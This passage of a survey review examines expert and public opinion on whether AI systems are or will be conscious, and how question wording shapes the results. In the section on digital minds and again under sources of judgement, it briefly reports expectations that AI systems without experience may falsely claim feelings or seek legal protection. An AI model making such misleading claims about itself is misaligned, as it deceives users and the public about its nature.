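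Only 18 of the 67 participants were specialists in digital minds. Another 18 worked on AI research or policy, 7 were professional forecasters, 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics, and 4 reported no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad point out that the broader sample of AI researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues gave a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050. Recruitment may have raised the figures in Caviola and Saad's survey, but it is unlikely to fully explain the 2050 date, since the broader sample gave that date too.

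The definition requires roughly human welfare capacity, which makes digital minds harder to create, so the same participants should have given at least as high a probability to a computer with any experience at all. In PRISM's *Transcript* of an interview with Caviola, the interviewer, Will Millership, calls the 90% even more staggering because some very basic machine consciousness might well come first. But the definition also includes brain simulations, which participants thought were the most likely type to be capable of experience in principle. A person could be nearly certain about brain simulations and still think that no chatbot will ever feel anything.

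Participants expected the first digital mind to be an AI system based on machine learning, the family of methods that includes language models. They thought brain simulation was more likely to work in principle, but apparently expected machine learning to produce a digital mind sooner. Most (89%) also thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before artificial general intelligence. Caviola and Saad warn against concluding that these experts think consciousness requires general intelligence. Some may expect general intelligence very soon and have no idea when consciousness will follow.

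The forecasts also depend on factors unrelated to the nature of consciousness. Participants mentioned regulation, which might delay or prevent digital minds, and the risk that a catastrophe happens first. These factors help explain why the typical answer falls from 90% for "possible" to 73% for "ever created". A participant who became more pessimistic about politics could lower their forecast for 2050 without changing their view of machine consciousness.

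Caviola and Saad then told participants to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, and asked what would follow. Most expected that a sizable number of digital minds would consistently claim, without prompting, to have experiences or to deserve legal protection. They expected only a minority of AI systems without experience to make such claims systematically, and only a minority of digital minds to deny their own experience. If they are right, what a machine says about itself would be some evidence of whether it is conscious, but most claims to have experiences could still be false. For example, if 60% of a million digital minds and 5% of a hundred million other AI systems claimed to have experiences, 600,000 of the claims would be true and five million would be false. Caviola and Saad note that even a small percentage of misleading systems could be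 a very large number. Participants also expected society to be divided over whether digital minds exist, even ten years after the first one is created.

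## AI researchers and the public compared

Most surveys cover either experts or the public, so they can't test whether the public sees minds in chatbots where experts see none, as people who write about AI often assume. Between 8 and 30 May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults the same questions about subjective experience. They know of no earlier published comparison between the public and AI researchers in general.

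### Who answered, and what they read first

The researchers had all published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. The members of the public came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and were recruited using quotas for sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. To catch people who weren't reading, the team asked them to name the current year but told them in the small print to select 2021. Of 838 people, 12 failed this check.

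The two groups differed in much more than expertise. Men made up 85% of the researchers and 48% of the public. Four in five researchers were between 26 and 45, compared with 37% of the public. Fewer than half of the researchers lived in North America. On a seven-point scale of religiosity, 61% of researchers and 33% of the public chose the lowest point. More than half of the researchers used tools like ChatGPT every day, compared with fewer than a fifth of the public. Any of these differences could produce a gap in opinion that has little to do with knowing how AI works.

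Both groups read the same definition of subjective experience, which covered perceiving as well as feeling. They could reread it by moving the cursor over the term.

### Similar forecasts, with more doubt among the public

About half of each group, chosen at random, estimated the probability that an AI system with subjective experience existed in 2024, and that one would exist in 2034 and in 2100. In the table, "middle half" is the range of answers left after removing the lowest and highest quarters.

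| Year | Researchers: median | Researchers: middle half | Public: median | Public: middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1% | 0–10% | 5% | 0–25% |
| 2034 | 25% | 5–60% | 30% | 7–60% |
| 2100 | 70% | 30–95% | 60% | 24–95% |

Estimates varied far more within each group than between the two groups. The median probabilities for 2034 were five percentage points apart, but the middle half of each group's answers spanned more than 50 points. The other respondents instead named the year by which such a system would be 50% likely, and the median was 2050 in both groups.

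The medians for 2024 are low, but some respondents gave much higher answers, which raised the means to 12% for researchers and 16% for the public. That four-point gap is too small to rule out chance, given how many comparisons Dreksler and colleagues made.

Both groups also estimated the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would never exist. The median estimate was 10% among researchers and 25% among the public, and the means were 29% and 37%. This difference remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. It was the clearest gap in the forecasts, and it showed the public to be more sceptical than the researchers, contrary to the common assumption.

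Means, unlike medians, can be added, so they give a rough estimate of the chance each group assigned to conscious AI first arriving after 2100. Researchers on average gave a 61% chance that it will arrive by 2100 and a 29% chance that it never will, which leaves about 10%. The public's means, 58% and 37%, leave about 5%. Both groups therefore seem to think that if conscious AI hasn't arrived by 2100, it probably never will.

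Respondents also guessed each group's median answer for 2034. Each group expected the other to give the higher figure. The average researcher guessed 44% for AI researchers and 53% for the public, while the average member of the public guessed 44% for the public and 48% for researchers. The true medians were 25% for researchers and 30% for the public. Both groups overestimated how ready people in either group were to believe in conscious AI, and each overestimated the other's median by about 23 points.

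### Eight capacities of mind

Before seeing the full definition of subjective experience, respondents considered eight capacities, each described in one line. For each, they chose the earliest date when at least one AI system would be more likely than not to have it: 2024, 2034, "2100 or later" or "never". The table gives the two extremes.

| Capacity | Researchers: 2024 | Public: 2024 | Researchers: never | Public: never |
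|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 40% | 59% | 1% | 6% |
| Perception and awareness | 41% | 25% | 2% | 18% |
| Motivation and action | 26% | 14% | 6% | 27% |
| Subjective experience | 17% | 18% | 12% | 24% |
| Pleasure, pain and similar states | 11% | 6% | 21% | 47% |
| Free will | 10% | 10% | 25% | 35% |
| Self-awareness | 8% | 11% | 14% | 31% |
| Emotions | 6% | 5% | 26% | 52% |

The public chose "never" more often than researchers did for every capacity. About half of the public thought that no AI would ever feel emotions, or pleasure and pain. Researchers were roughly half as likely to think so.

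The two groups differed less consistently about the AI of 2024. The public was much more likely than researchers to credit it with intelligence, which the questionnaire described as being able to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments. Researchers may have had more of the systems' failures in mind. They were more likely to credit AI with perception and awareness of the world, perhaps because their field routinely uses "perception" for tasks like recognising objects in a photograph. The groups hardly differed on subjective experience.

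The intelligence gap disappears in the statistical test that Dreksler and colleagues ran. They scored the four answers from 1 to 4 and compared the averages. More of the public chose 2024, but more of them also chose "never", and these differences partly cancel out in the average. The 19-point gap in the share who thought AI was *already* intelligent is about seven times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between samples this big), so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

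The same people answered for all eight capacities, so subtracting one percentage from another again gives the minimum share who credited AI with one capacity but not the other. At least 41% of the public (59% − 18%) credited the AI of 2024 with intelligence but not with subjective experience. Among researchers, the minimum is 23%.

At least 23% of the public (47% − 24%) thought AI might one day have some kind of subjective experience but would never feel pleasure or pain. Such an AI might, for example, experience color without finding anything pleasant or painful. Researchers who answered a separate question about AI that can suffer also gave it lower probabilities than subjective experience in general.

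The results are harder to interpret because respondents understood the terms in different ways. Each respondent saw one of three terms, "consciousness", "sentience" or "agency", and ticked the capacities they thought it requires. Only 53% of researchers and 51% of the public thought that consciousness requires subjective experience, which is how many philosophers define it. By contrast, 79% of researchers and 88% of the public thought it requires self-awareness, and 36% of researchers and 61% of the public thought it requires emotions. When a survey asks whether ChatGPT is "conscious" without defining the word, many people may therefore be considering whether it knows that it exists and has emotions.

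### Which tasks seem to need a mind

Dreksler and colleagues listed 13 tasks and asked whether an AI system would need subjective experience to do each one at least as well as a skilled human. The table gives the share who said yes, excluding the few who answered "I don't know".

| Task | Researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as a therapist | 46% | 73% |
| Decide fair sentences as a judge | 35% | 65% |
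| Write a book that captures the complexity of the human condition | 37% | 62% |
| Make a film that deeply resonates with the respondent | 32% | 53% |
| Compose music that evokes complex emotions in the respondent | 28% | 49% |
| Work as a teacher | 23% | 40% |
| Help to run a political campaign | 21% | 35% |
| Develop an important new scientific theory | 26% | 33% |
| Pass for a human in an online chat | 21% | 33% |
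| Make a blockbuster film | 20% | 28% |
| Write a best-selling novel | 17% | 28% |
| Compose a Top 40 song | 13% | 25% |
| Build up vast wealth through financial decisions | 10% | 21% |

The public's figure was higher for every task, and after correction the difference remained for all but the blockbuster and the scientific theory. No task convinced a majority of researchers.

The two groups nevertheless ranked the tasks in much the same order, with therapy first and making money last. Both also distinguished popular success from emotional depth. In each group, more than twice as many people thought that writing a book about the human condition requires experience as thought that writing a best-seller does, and the answers about songs and films followed the same pattern. Respondents seem to have believed that a machine could learn what sells without feeling anything, but that moving people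 without feeling is harder. Passing for a human in conversation, which Turing's test measures, came well down the list.

One might conclude that the public is ready to see a mind in any AI that does a good enough job. The answers support something weaker. Let T stand for "this AI is as good a therapist as a skilled human" and E for "this AI has subjective experience". To say that therapy requires experience is to accept

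T → E, which is equivalent to not-E → not-T.

A person who holds this belief and meets an excellent AI therapist could conclude that it has experiences. If they are sure that machines feel nothing, they could instead conclude that it isn't really an excellent therapist, however much its clients like it. The second response could be common, given how many of the public said that AI will never feel emotions. A person can also drop the belief when a machine without any apparent inner life does the job well.

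The answers about online chat give some indication of how people judge AI in practice, since the chatbots of 2024 could already hold a fairly convincing conversation. With "don't know" answers included in the totals, 31% of the public said that passing for a human in an online chat requires experience, but only 18% thought any existing AI more likely than not to have it. If those figures apply to the same people, at least 13% thought a convincing chat requires experience but did not think any existing chatbot was likely to have it. They must have either found the chatbots unconvincing or not connected their two answers.

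For each of the 13 tasks, most of the AI researchers asked thought that an AI system could do it without experiencing anything, so they had less reason than the public to infer a mind from its performance. But this view also leaves them without an obvious test for subjective experience. Both groups gave a median probability of 60% that humans would be able to tell if an AI system had subjective experience.

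### Whose judgement people would rely on

Respondents each rated some of eight sources of opinion on how important they would be in determining whether an AI system has subjective experience. Both groups rated technical AI experts highest, with 77% of researchers and 78% of the public calling their views "very" or "extremely" important. Neuroscientists and psychologists came close, at 75% and 73%. Philosophers who study consciousness scored much lower, at 58% and 54%.

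The public put more weight than researchers did on three sources, including experts on the ethics of AI (77% versus 66%) and the public itself (45% versus 32%).

The third was the AI system's own statements about its experience, which 48% of the public but only 34% of researchers rated very or extremely important. This result should worry anyone who fears that chatbots will mislead people about having feelings. A chatbot learns to talk about feelings from text that people wrote about theirs, so it can produce a moving description of loneliness whether or not it has ever been lonely. The specialists whom Caviola and Saad surveyed expected some AI systems without experience to claim that they have it. But people who rate a system's statements as very important wouldn't necessarily believe its claims of experience, and they may also take its denials seriously.

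Respondents scored each source separately and could call every one they saw extremely important, so these ratings don't show whom people would trust to settle the matter.

### Experience and moral concern

The median researcher needed to be 65% confident that an AI system had subjective experience before showing it some moral consideration, described in the questionnaire as treating it as mattering for its own sake. The median member of the public needed to be 67% confident.

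Researchers and the public differed more over which capacities matter morally. Among the public, 48% said that intelligence contributes at least moderately to deserving moral consideration, compared with 28% of researchers. The public was also more likely to think that AI was already intelligent. Some people may therefore come to care about AI systems without believing that the systems feel anything.

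Responses to another question support the same conclusion. Dreksler and colleagues asked whether society should protect the welfare of various groups for their own sake. For AI systems *with* subjective experience, 46% of researchers and 43% of the public agreed. For AI systems *without* it, 12% of researchers and 22% of the public agreed. Because the question specified that these systems had no subjective experience, the public's higher agreement can't come from a mistaken belief that they are conscious, unless respondents overlooked the wording.

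Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never build AI systems with subjective experience, compared with 17% of researchers. A majority of the public (59%) thought such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without subjective experience.

### What other surveys of the public found

In mid-2023, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US adults to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 (a definite no) to 100 (a definite yes). Two-thirds chose a number above 1.

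That two-thirds figure made headlines. A press release from Colombatto's university, University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024), followed the question with "Most people say yes". Live Science's headline, *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, also misdescribed a sample of US adults as ChatGPT users. Both headlines count anyone who chose a rating above the lowest as a believer, even someone who chose 2 out of 100. Colombatto described the range more carefully in Imprint's *Tool or conscious entity?*, explaining that some people attribute only a little consciousness to ChatGPT while others think it is as conscious as a human.

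In a second study, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) put the same question to 410 US adults in July and August 2024. This time 43% chose 1 and 57% chose something higher. The median rating was 6 and the mean 21.5, so half of the participants placed ChatGPT within five points of the bottom of the scale. The median is close to the 5% that the public gave in May 2024 for any existing AI system, but the two numbers measure slightly different things, because a rating of 6 might mean a small chance of consciousness or a faint degree of it.

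The share choosing 1 rose by about ten percentage points in 13 months, more than sampling error would usually produce. People may have become more sceptical as chatbots grew familiar. But the second study wasn't an exact repeat of the first, because its participants also took a quiz with advice from ChatGPT, half of them before rating the chatbot. The quiz probably didn't lower the ratings, since participants who took it first gave slightly higher ones.

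Colombatto and colleagues also asked participants to rate ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states on a similar scale. Ratings averaged 59 for the ten states related to intelligence, such as planning, memory and reasoning, and 12 for the ten related to experience, such as fear, hope and pleasure. Respondents to Dreksler and colleagues' questionnaire made the same distinction between thinking and feeling in machines.

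The quiz tested whether these beliefs affect behaviour. Participants said which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they believed was ChatGPT's answer, and could then change their own. The answers actually came from earlier participants, and only about 62% of them were right. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious were no more likely to take its advice, and if anything took it slightly less often (a correlation of −0.10). People who rated it as more intelligent took its advice more often. For this kind of everyday reliance, how intelligent people think a chatbot is seems to matter more than whether they think it is conscious.

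The longest-running project is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which began in 2021 and is run by Sentience Institute. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis et al., 2024) reports one wave from 2021 and two from 2023, with 3,500 responses in total from nationally representative samples of US adults. Roughly a fifth of respondents thought that some existing AI was sentient, and about a tenth thought ChatGPT was. Respondents attributed more mind to AI in 2021 than the researchers had predicted, and more still by 2023. Sentience Institute collected another wave in 2025.

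AIMS also helps check the other studies, because in 2024 its team compared a nationally representative sample with one from Prolific, the site where both Dreksler and Colombatto recruited participants. According to Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024*, the Prolific users were better educated, more liberal and more experienced with AI. They also showed less moral concern for AI and saw less risk in it, even after the team adjusted for demographic differences. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* concludes that such samples can't readily replace representative ones. Dreksler and colleagues may therefore have understated how much the US public worries about AI, and perhaps its moral concern for AI. Their 18% figure for subjective experience in existing AI is still close to the one-fifth that AIMS found for sentience.

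None of these surveys asked the public whether a language model understands language, so their results can't be compared directly with the 51-to-49 split among language-processing researchers. The closest items are "knowing", "communication" and "reasoning", from the mental states listed by Colombatto and colleagues. The public rated what ChatGPT could do in 2024, while the researchers were asked in 2022 whether some text-only model could understand language in principle. A person might say that ChatGPT communicates very well and still agree with the 49% of researchers who rejected that possibility.

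### Does the public see too many minds?

*Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026) has a section titled "Over-attribution to LLMs" (large language models), whose main evidence is that most US participants attributed some consciousness to ChatGPT. By that standard, AI researchers over-attribute too. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that a system with subjective experience existed in 2024, so at least half gave 1% or more. This does not show that most AI researchers think AI is conscious, and the public's answers should be read the same way.

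For the most part, the public did not attribute more to AI than AI researchers did. The public gave slightly higher probabilities for existing systems, but the difference could be due to chance. It was more doubtful than researchers about the long run, and far more doubtful that AI would ever feel emotions or pain. Intelligence was the only capacity that the public credited to existing AI much more often than researchers did, and researchers are so divided over whether current models are intelligent that the public's answer can't simply count as a mistake.

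"Over-attribution" can also mean attributing more consciousness to AI systems than they have. No survey can measure that, because there is no agreed answer to compare people's beliefs with. *AI and Consciousness* argues that "the experts do not know" and that society won't find out soon. AI researchers are also an odd standard for judging the public's beliefs. They know how the systems work, but few of them study consciousness, and most of them rated the opinions of neuroscientists and psychologists as highly important. Even if researchers and the public agreed, both could be wrong.

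A better reason to doubt the public's judgment is how people form their opinions. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier study of which features of a chatbot's replies make it seem conscious. Signs of self-reflection and emotion had more effect than apparent knowledge, and the same feature made some people see more consciousness and others less. Companies can easily train a chatbot to sound reflective or emotional, so a person who judges by such signs could be right about today's chatbots and still be easily fooled by future ones. People who work in the industry are also at risk. In 2022, after long conversations with Google's chatbot LaMDA about emotions and self-awareness, a Google engineer announced that it was sentient.

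The averages can also hide a convinced minority. A quarter of the public gave at least a 25% chance that an AI system with subjective experience already existed in 2024, and a quarter of researchers gave at least 10%. The AIMS figures suggest that a tenth of US adults believe ChatGPT is sentient, which would be more than 25 million people.

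## How question wording and answer options change the results

The percentages in these surveys depend on the questions as well as on the people answering them. Changing a word, adding a "not sure" box or counting the answers differently can move a result by 20 points or more. The best way to measure such an effect is to assign people to different versions at random, so that the groups differ only in what they read, but few of the surveys did this. Most of the evidence comes from weaker comparisons between the same people's answers to different questions, or from comparisons between separate surveys, which are weaker still.

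### The choice of mental word

When Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience would exist in 2100, the median answer was 70%. When they asked about AI that can suffer, the median was 40%. This is a large drop, considering that they had already given pain as an example in their definition of subjective experience.

Some drop makes sense, because anything that suffers has experiences, but a system could have experiences without ever suffering. In symbols, with S for "AI that can suffer exists" and E for "AI with subjective experience exists":

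P(S) = P(E) × P(S given E)

The mean answers were 41% for suffering and 61% for experience. If the people who answered each question held the same views, they gave roughly a two-thirds chance (41 ÷ 61) that AI able to suffer will exist in 2100 if AI with experience does. That opinion is coherent, and it would explain much of the drop even if nobody was confused about the words.

This comparison is only suggestive, because the questions differed in more than that one word. The suffering question came near the end of a questionnaire that took about half an hour, under an introduction about managing the risks of sentient AI. It also went to a different subset of researchers (254 people, compared with 265 for the forecast about experience).

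An earlier part of the same survey allows a fairer comparison. There, 570 researchers saw eight mental capacities side by side and chose a date for each. For subjective experience, 59% chose 2024 or 2034, compared with 42% for states like pleasure and pain. The people, the page and the answer options were the same, so the 17-point difference must come from what the researchers thought of the two capacities as described.

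One result looks like an effect of how the questions were presented. Of the 254 researchers who answered the suffering questions, 33% said AI capable of suffering could never become reality. But 21% of the 570 had said that AI would never be more likely than not to have states like pleasure or pain. Anyone who had chosen a date for those states should have accepted that suffering AI was at least possible, unless they expected machines to feel pleasure but not pain. So no more than about 21% should have ruled it out. The 12-point difference is too large to put down to chance. The grimmer wording may have caused it, but so may the talk of risk or the yes-or-no format.

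The public also gives very different answers depending on whether a question is about thinking or feeling. In the 2023 AIMS survey, US adults rated current AI on sliders from 0 to 100 (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*). The average was 67 for "thinking analytically", 54 for "being rational" and 37 for both "experiencing emotions" and "having feelings".

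### What respondents take the words to mean

Dreksler and colleagues ran an experiment on what people mean by mental words, rather than what they believe about machines. They randomly assigned each respondent the word "consciousness", "sentience" or "agency" and asked which capacities it requires.

Just over half of researchers (53%) and of the public (51%) thought that "consciousness" requires subjective experience. Among researchers, 55% said the same of "sentience" but only 27% said it of "agency". Among the public, the figures were 49% for "sentience" and 45% for "agency", and the differences between the three terms were small enough that they could be due to chance. Specialists use "sentience" more narrowly, to mean the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, but only 40% of researchers and 59% of the public said that it requires such experiences.

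These figures may exaggerate the confusion. At that point respondents had read only one line describing subjective experience as "experiences that feel like something from a single point of view". Someone who had never seen the phrase might not have recognised it as a description of what they call consciousness. Dreksler and colleagues mention this possibility, and add that some people may not have thought hard about the list.

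Even so, the result is a problem for every survey that asks whether AI is "conscious" without defining the word. Suppose everyone agreed that a certain machine has experiences but no emotions. The 36% of researchers and 61% of the public who think consciousness requires emotions would have to say that the machine isn't conscious. A survey would then find a gap of up to 25 points between researchers and the public, even though they agreed about the machine.

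The opposite error is also possible. A person who thinks consciousness requires only awareness of one's surroundings might call a self-driving car conscious without believing there is anything it is like to be one.

The problem is probably smallest in the poll of philosophers, who had some university training in the technical sense of the word. It is more serious in Højer and colleagues' survey, where researchers from many fields used their own definitions of consciousness.

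### "Is", "will be" and "could be"

If an AI system is conscious now, then conscious AI exists at some time and is therefore possible. Agreement should therefore rise as a question moves from "is" to "will be" to "could be". It does in the surveys, sometimes by a wide margin. Among philosophers surveyed in 2020, 3% thought that some current AI systems were conscious, and 39% thought that some future ones would be. In Caviola and Saad's survey, specialists gave a median probability of 73% that someone will create a digital mind and 90% that one is possible.

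Both comparisons use the same respondents, as does a third from the questions about suffering. The 254 researchers gave a median probability of 0% that AI able to suffer existed in 2024 and 40% that it will exist in 2100, and 67% of them said it could become reality at some point. The last figure is a share of people, not a probability. In all three comparisons, the answers differ because the questions do, not because people contradicted themselves. It is a mistake to report the answer to one question as the answer to another.

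Comparisons between surveys, such as the one between consciousness researchers and philosophers, are less reliable because the surveys differ in their respondents and answer options as well as in the verb in the question.

Nobody has measured how much agreement changes when a statement says that existing models understand language rather than that a model could. Michael and colleagues used "could" in both of their statements about language understanding and had no matching statement about the models of 2022. In their survey, 51% accepted that a text-only model could understand language, but that share might have been 40% or 10% if the statement had been about existing models.

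### Giving a definition or leaving it out

Respondents are more likely to be answering the same question if the survey defines "understand." The usual objection is that a definition presupposes an answer, which is one reason Michael and colleagues left the word undefined.

In the AIMS survey, each page that used the term "robots/AIs" began by defining them as "intelligent entities built by humans". Some of the questions then asked participants to rate the extent to which AI thinks analytically. Participants who accepted the definition had already been told that AI is intelligent, which could easily have raised their ratings.

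In a later wave, Anthis and colleagues asked the same question about large language models, which they defined in more technical terms as algorithms that "can recognize, summarize, and generate text". The average rating for analytical thinking was 58, compared with 67 for robots/AIs, and the rating for having feelings was 32, compared with 37. People may see less of a mind in language models than in AI generally, but the definition of robots/AIs also covered virtual copies of human brains and machines that don't exist yet, so the two groups weren't picturing the same things. The groups were also separate samples, recruited in the same way but some weeks apart, and respondents weren't randomly assigned to one term or the other.

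Some definitions of "understanding" leave open whether a language model could have it. If "understanding a story" means keeping a consistent internal record of its events, researchers can still disagree about whether a text-only model could do that. Critics may reject the definition, so a report of the results should include it. If half of researchers answered yes, it would be fair to report that half think a text-only model could keep track of a story. Reporting only that half think it could "understand" would assume a view about what understanding is.

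Leaving words undefined also has advantages. Anthis and colleagues defined only a handful of terms, partly to spare participants effort and partly to limit the influence of their own phrasing. They regard differences in how people interpret the remaining terms as part of the public opinion they want to track. This approach works for a survey about how people talk and think about AI, but less well for finding out whether researchers expect different things of machines. The 2022 survey used one word for both purposes.

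### What respondents have just read

What people read or watch before a question can also affect their answers, even if the question stays the same. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested this with 470 US adults who had no special knowledge of AI. Participants were randomly assigned to watch either no video or one of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The videos shared a narrator, introduction and conclusion. Everyone then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

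Participants who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The machine and tool videos changed some attitudes, including trust in the models' output, but not beliefs about mental capacities. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern nine months later in a second study with 604 people.

This was a proper experiment, but it didn't test question wording, since all the groups rated the same 40 capacities. The participants also weren't experts, who may be harder to sway with a short video. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about questions that come late in a long survey. The researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues had spent most of half an hour thinking about machines with inner lives by the time they reached the questions about suffering.

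### Middle options, "never" and dates

The 2022 survey of language-processing researchers had no neutral option, but many people can be unsure when a survey lets them say so. In the AIMS survey, Anthis and colleagues asked US adults whether any existing AI was sentient, and 19% said yes, 42% said no and 39% said they weren't sure.

The usual summary of the survey is that one in five Americans thinks some AI is sentient. Excluding undecided respondents, as Michael and colleagues excluded people who opted out, would raise that to 31% (18.8 ÷ 61.0). If the survey had forced the undecided to choose, the result could have been between 19% and 58%.

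Language researchers may have firmer views on the 2022 statements than the public has on sentience. But if a quarter of them had picked a neutral option, in equal numbers from each side, the result would have been about 38% in favour, 37% against and 25% neutral. The two sides would still be evenly matched, but the field would look less polarized and more uncertain.

Dreksler and colleagues tested whether the format of a forecasting question changes the answers. They randomly assigned half of each sample to give probabilities and the other half to name the years by which the likelihood would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Those who named years could not answer "never". The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the years at which the curves reached 50%. They found no significant difference between the formats (p = 0.88).

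The two question formats gave similar results for the middle of the forecasts, but not for the far end. Members of the public who named years gave a median of 2075 for a 90% likelihood, while those who gave probabilities put the chance at only 60% for 2100, 25 years later. Researchers who named years gave 2100 for a 90% likelihood, while those who gave probabilities put the chance at 70% for that year.

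The lack of a "never" option probably explains much of this. A quarter of the public thought it at least 70% likely that AI with subjective experience will never exist, so they had no correct year to give when asked when it would be 50% or 90% likely. They had to make up a year or enter a very distant one. Dreksler and colleagues excluded answers of 9999 or later, and they warn that the format may have produced forecasts that are too early.

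The dates offered as answers also seem to matter. The question about eight capacities offered no date between 2034 and 2100. As many as 59% of researchers picked 2024 or 2034 for subjective experience, meaning they thought it more likely than not by 2034. But when researchers later gave a probability for 2034, the median was 25%, so at most half can have thought it more likely than not.

Someone who expected conscious AI around 2050 had no good option in the earlier question. Strictly, they should have picked "2100 or later", but many may have picked 2034 because it is much closer to 2050. The public's answers follow the same pattern, as 54% picked 2024 or 2034 but the median probability for 2034 was 30%. Respondents had also read a fuller definition by the time they gave probabilities, so the choice of dates may not explain the whole difference.

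### Where to draw the line

When a survey question uses a scale with several points, someone has to decide which answers count as a yes before reporting a percentage. That decision can affect the percentage more than the respondents' answers do.

Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Features That Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-Based AI*, surveyed 123 people in South Korea. Each participant read 99 passages by Anthropic's chatbot Claude 3 Opus and scored how conscious it seemed in each. At the end, they rated the likelihood that the chatbot had subjective consciousness, from 1 (completely unlikely) to 5. Eleven people chose 1, 18 chose 2, 37 chose 3, 38 chose 4 and 19 chose 5.

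Kang and colleagues report that over 90% of respondents indicated that AI could experience consciousness "in some way". This figure includes everyone who chose 2 or more. The table shows the percentage for the same 123 answers at every possible cut-off.

| Answers counted as a yes | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or higher | 112 | 91% |
| 3 or higher | 94 | 76% |
| 4 or higher | 57 | 46% |
| 5 only | 19 | 15% |

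The rows are all arithmetically correct, but they support different claims. The top row counts everyone who didn't call consciousness completely unlikely, including 18 people who chose 2 and so presumably thought it unlikely. The 46% figure is a more natural measure of how many people believe the chatbot is conscious, because it counts those who chose an answer above the middle of the scale.

Kang and colleagues also asked participants how likely it was that one particular chatbot had consciousness, but presented the result as a belief about what AI could experience. Participants gave their ratings straight after reading 99 samples of the chatbot's writing, some of which contained expressions of emotion or reflections on its own nature. Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests that such reading could have raised the ratings, although Kang and colleagues had no comparison group that skipped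 it.

The same choice of threshold produced the two-thirds figure that appeared in headlines about ChatGPT and that Kang and colleagues repeat in their introduction. The best way to prevent this problem is to publish the whole distribution, as they did, so that readers can choose a different threshold.

### Three ways to rewrite the 2022 statement

The text-only statement combines a model that may not exist, an undefined verb and the low bar of "some non-trivial sense". A single answer can't show which of these a respondent was reacting to. Michael and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty with another of their statements, which grouped predicting people's emotions with predicting their gender identity and sexual orientation. After complaints from respondents, they suggested that future surveys split it up. The text-only statement could be split too, for example into these:

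- At least one existing model trained only on text understands English in some non-trivial sense.
- Some model trained only on text, with enough data and computing power, could answer questions about an unfamiliar novel as accurately as a careful adult reader.
- If a model trained only on text answered questions about unfamiliar novels that accurately, it would understand them in some non-trivial sense.

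The statement about existing models would measure opinion on systems that people can test, and comparing it with the original would show how much of the 51% depends on the word "could". But many leading models now learn from images too, so respondents might struggle to think of a good text-only example. A survey team would probably also want a multimodal version.

The statement about what some model could do with a novel would measure what abilities respondents expect models to have. It contains no mental verb such as "understand", so someone persuaded by Searle's Chinese room argument could agree with it. If researchers also split evenly on this statement, their dispute is at least partly about what machines will be able to do.

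The "if" statement would measure what respondents count as understanding. It assumes that models have the ability, so doubting that future models will have it is no reason to disagree.

Anyone who agrees that a model could read that well, and that reading that well is a kind of understanding, must also accept the original statement that a model could understand. If many people accept the first two claims but reject the original, they were probably answering something other than its literal meaning, such as whether they side with the enthusiasts for large models.

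To measure the effect of wording properly, a team would have to randomly assign respondents to different versions of the question, which takes a lot of people. If the 327 respondents of 2022 had been divided equally among the original and the three rewrites, each version would have gone to about 82 people, and two versions would have had to differ by about 15 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Asking everyone all four versions would give more precise comparisons, but people who have just answered one version may adjust their next answer to match. A team could get most of the benefits of both designs by randomly choosing which version each person sees first and then asking them the other three.

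## Differences by field, seniority, gender, region and use of AI

In the 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, 51% of respondents agreed that some text-only model could understand language, and 49% disagreed. Agreement was 61% in the United States compared with 31% in Europe, and 58% among men compared with 37% among women. The other surveys found smaller or less certain differences between groups, and none of them establishes why the groups differ.

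### Gender and region in the 2022 survey

The gender gap was not confined to questions about understanding. Michael and colleagues found statistically significant differences on all four of these statements:

| Statement | Men who agreed | Women who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Some text-only model could understand language | 58% | 37% |
| Text-only benchmarks can measure understanding | 43% | 21% |
| Some important problems will require explicit linguistic structure | 42% | 65% |
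| The carbon footprint of training large models should be a major concern | 51% | 78% |

Women in the sample were more doubtful about large-scale modelling in general, which may partly explain their answers about understanding. The sample had roughly 219 men and 82 women, so the 21-point gap between men and women on the text-only statement has a margin of error of about 12 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but its true size could be anywhere from about 9 to 33 points.

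The correlation between living in the US and agreement was 0.22 for both the text-only and the multimodal statement. The regional difference therefore seems to be about generative models in general. If people outside the US had objected mainly to training on text alone, as Bender and Koller do, the correlation should have been weaker for the multimodal statement, where the model could also learn from images.

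The regional difference also affects the overall agreement rate of 51%, because the US supplied 58% of respondents but only about 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Given that overall rate, about 37% of respondents outside the US must have agreed. If the US share of respondents had matched its share of the association's members, and opinions inside and outside the US had been the same as in the survey, overall agreement would have been about 46%.

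That is only a rough correction, because the association's membership differs from the survey's target population. Asia and the Pacific account for 26% of members but only 8% of respondents, or about 26 people. The calculation assumes that the missing Asian researchers would have answered like other respondents outside the US. About ten respondents came from China and three from India, which is too few to test that assumption.

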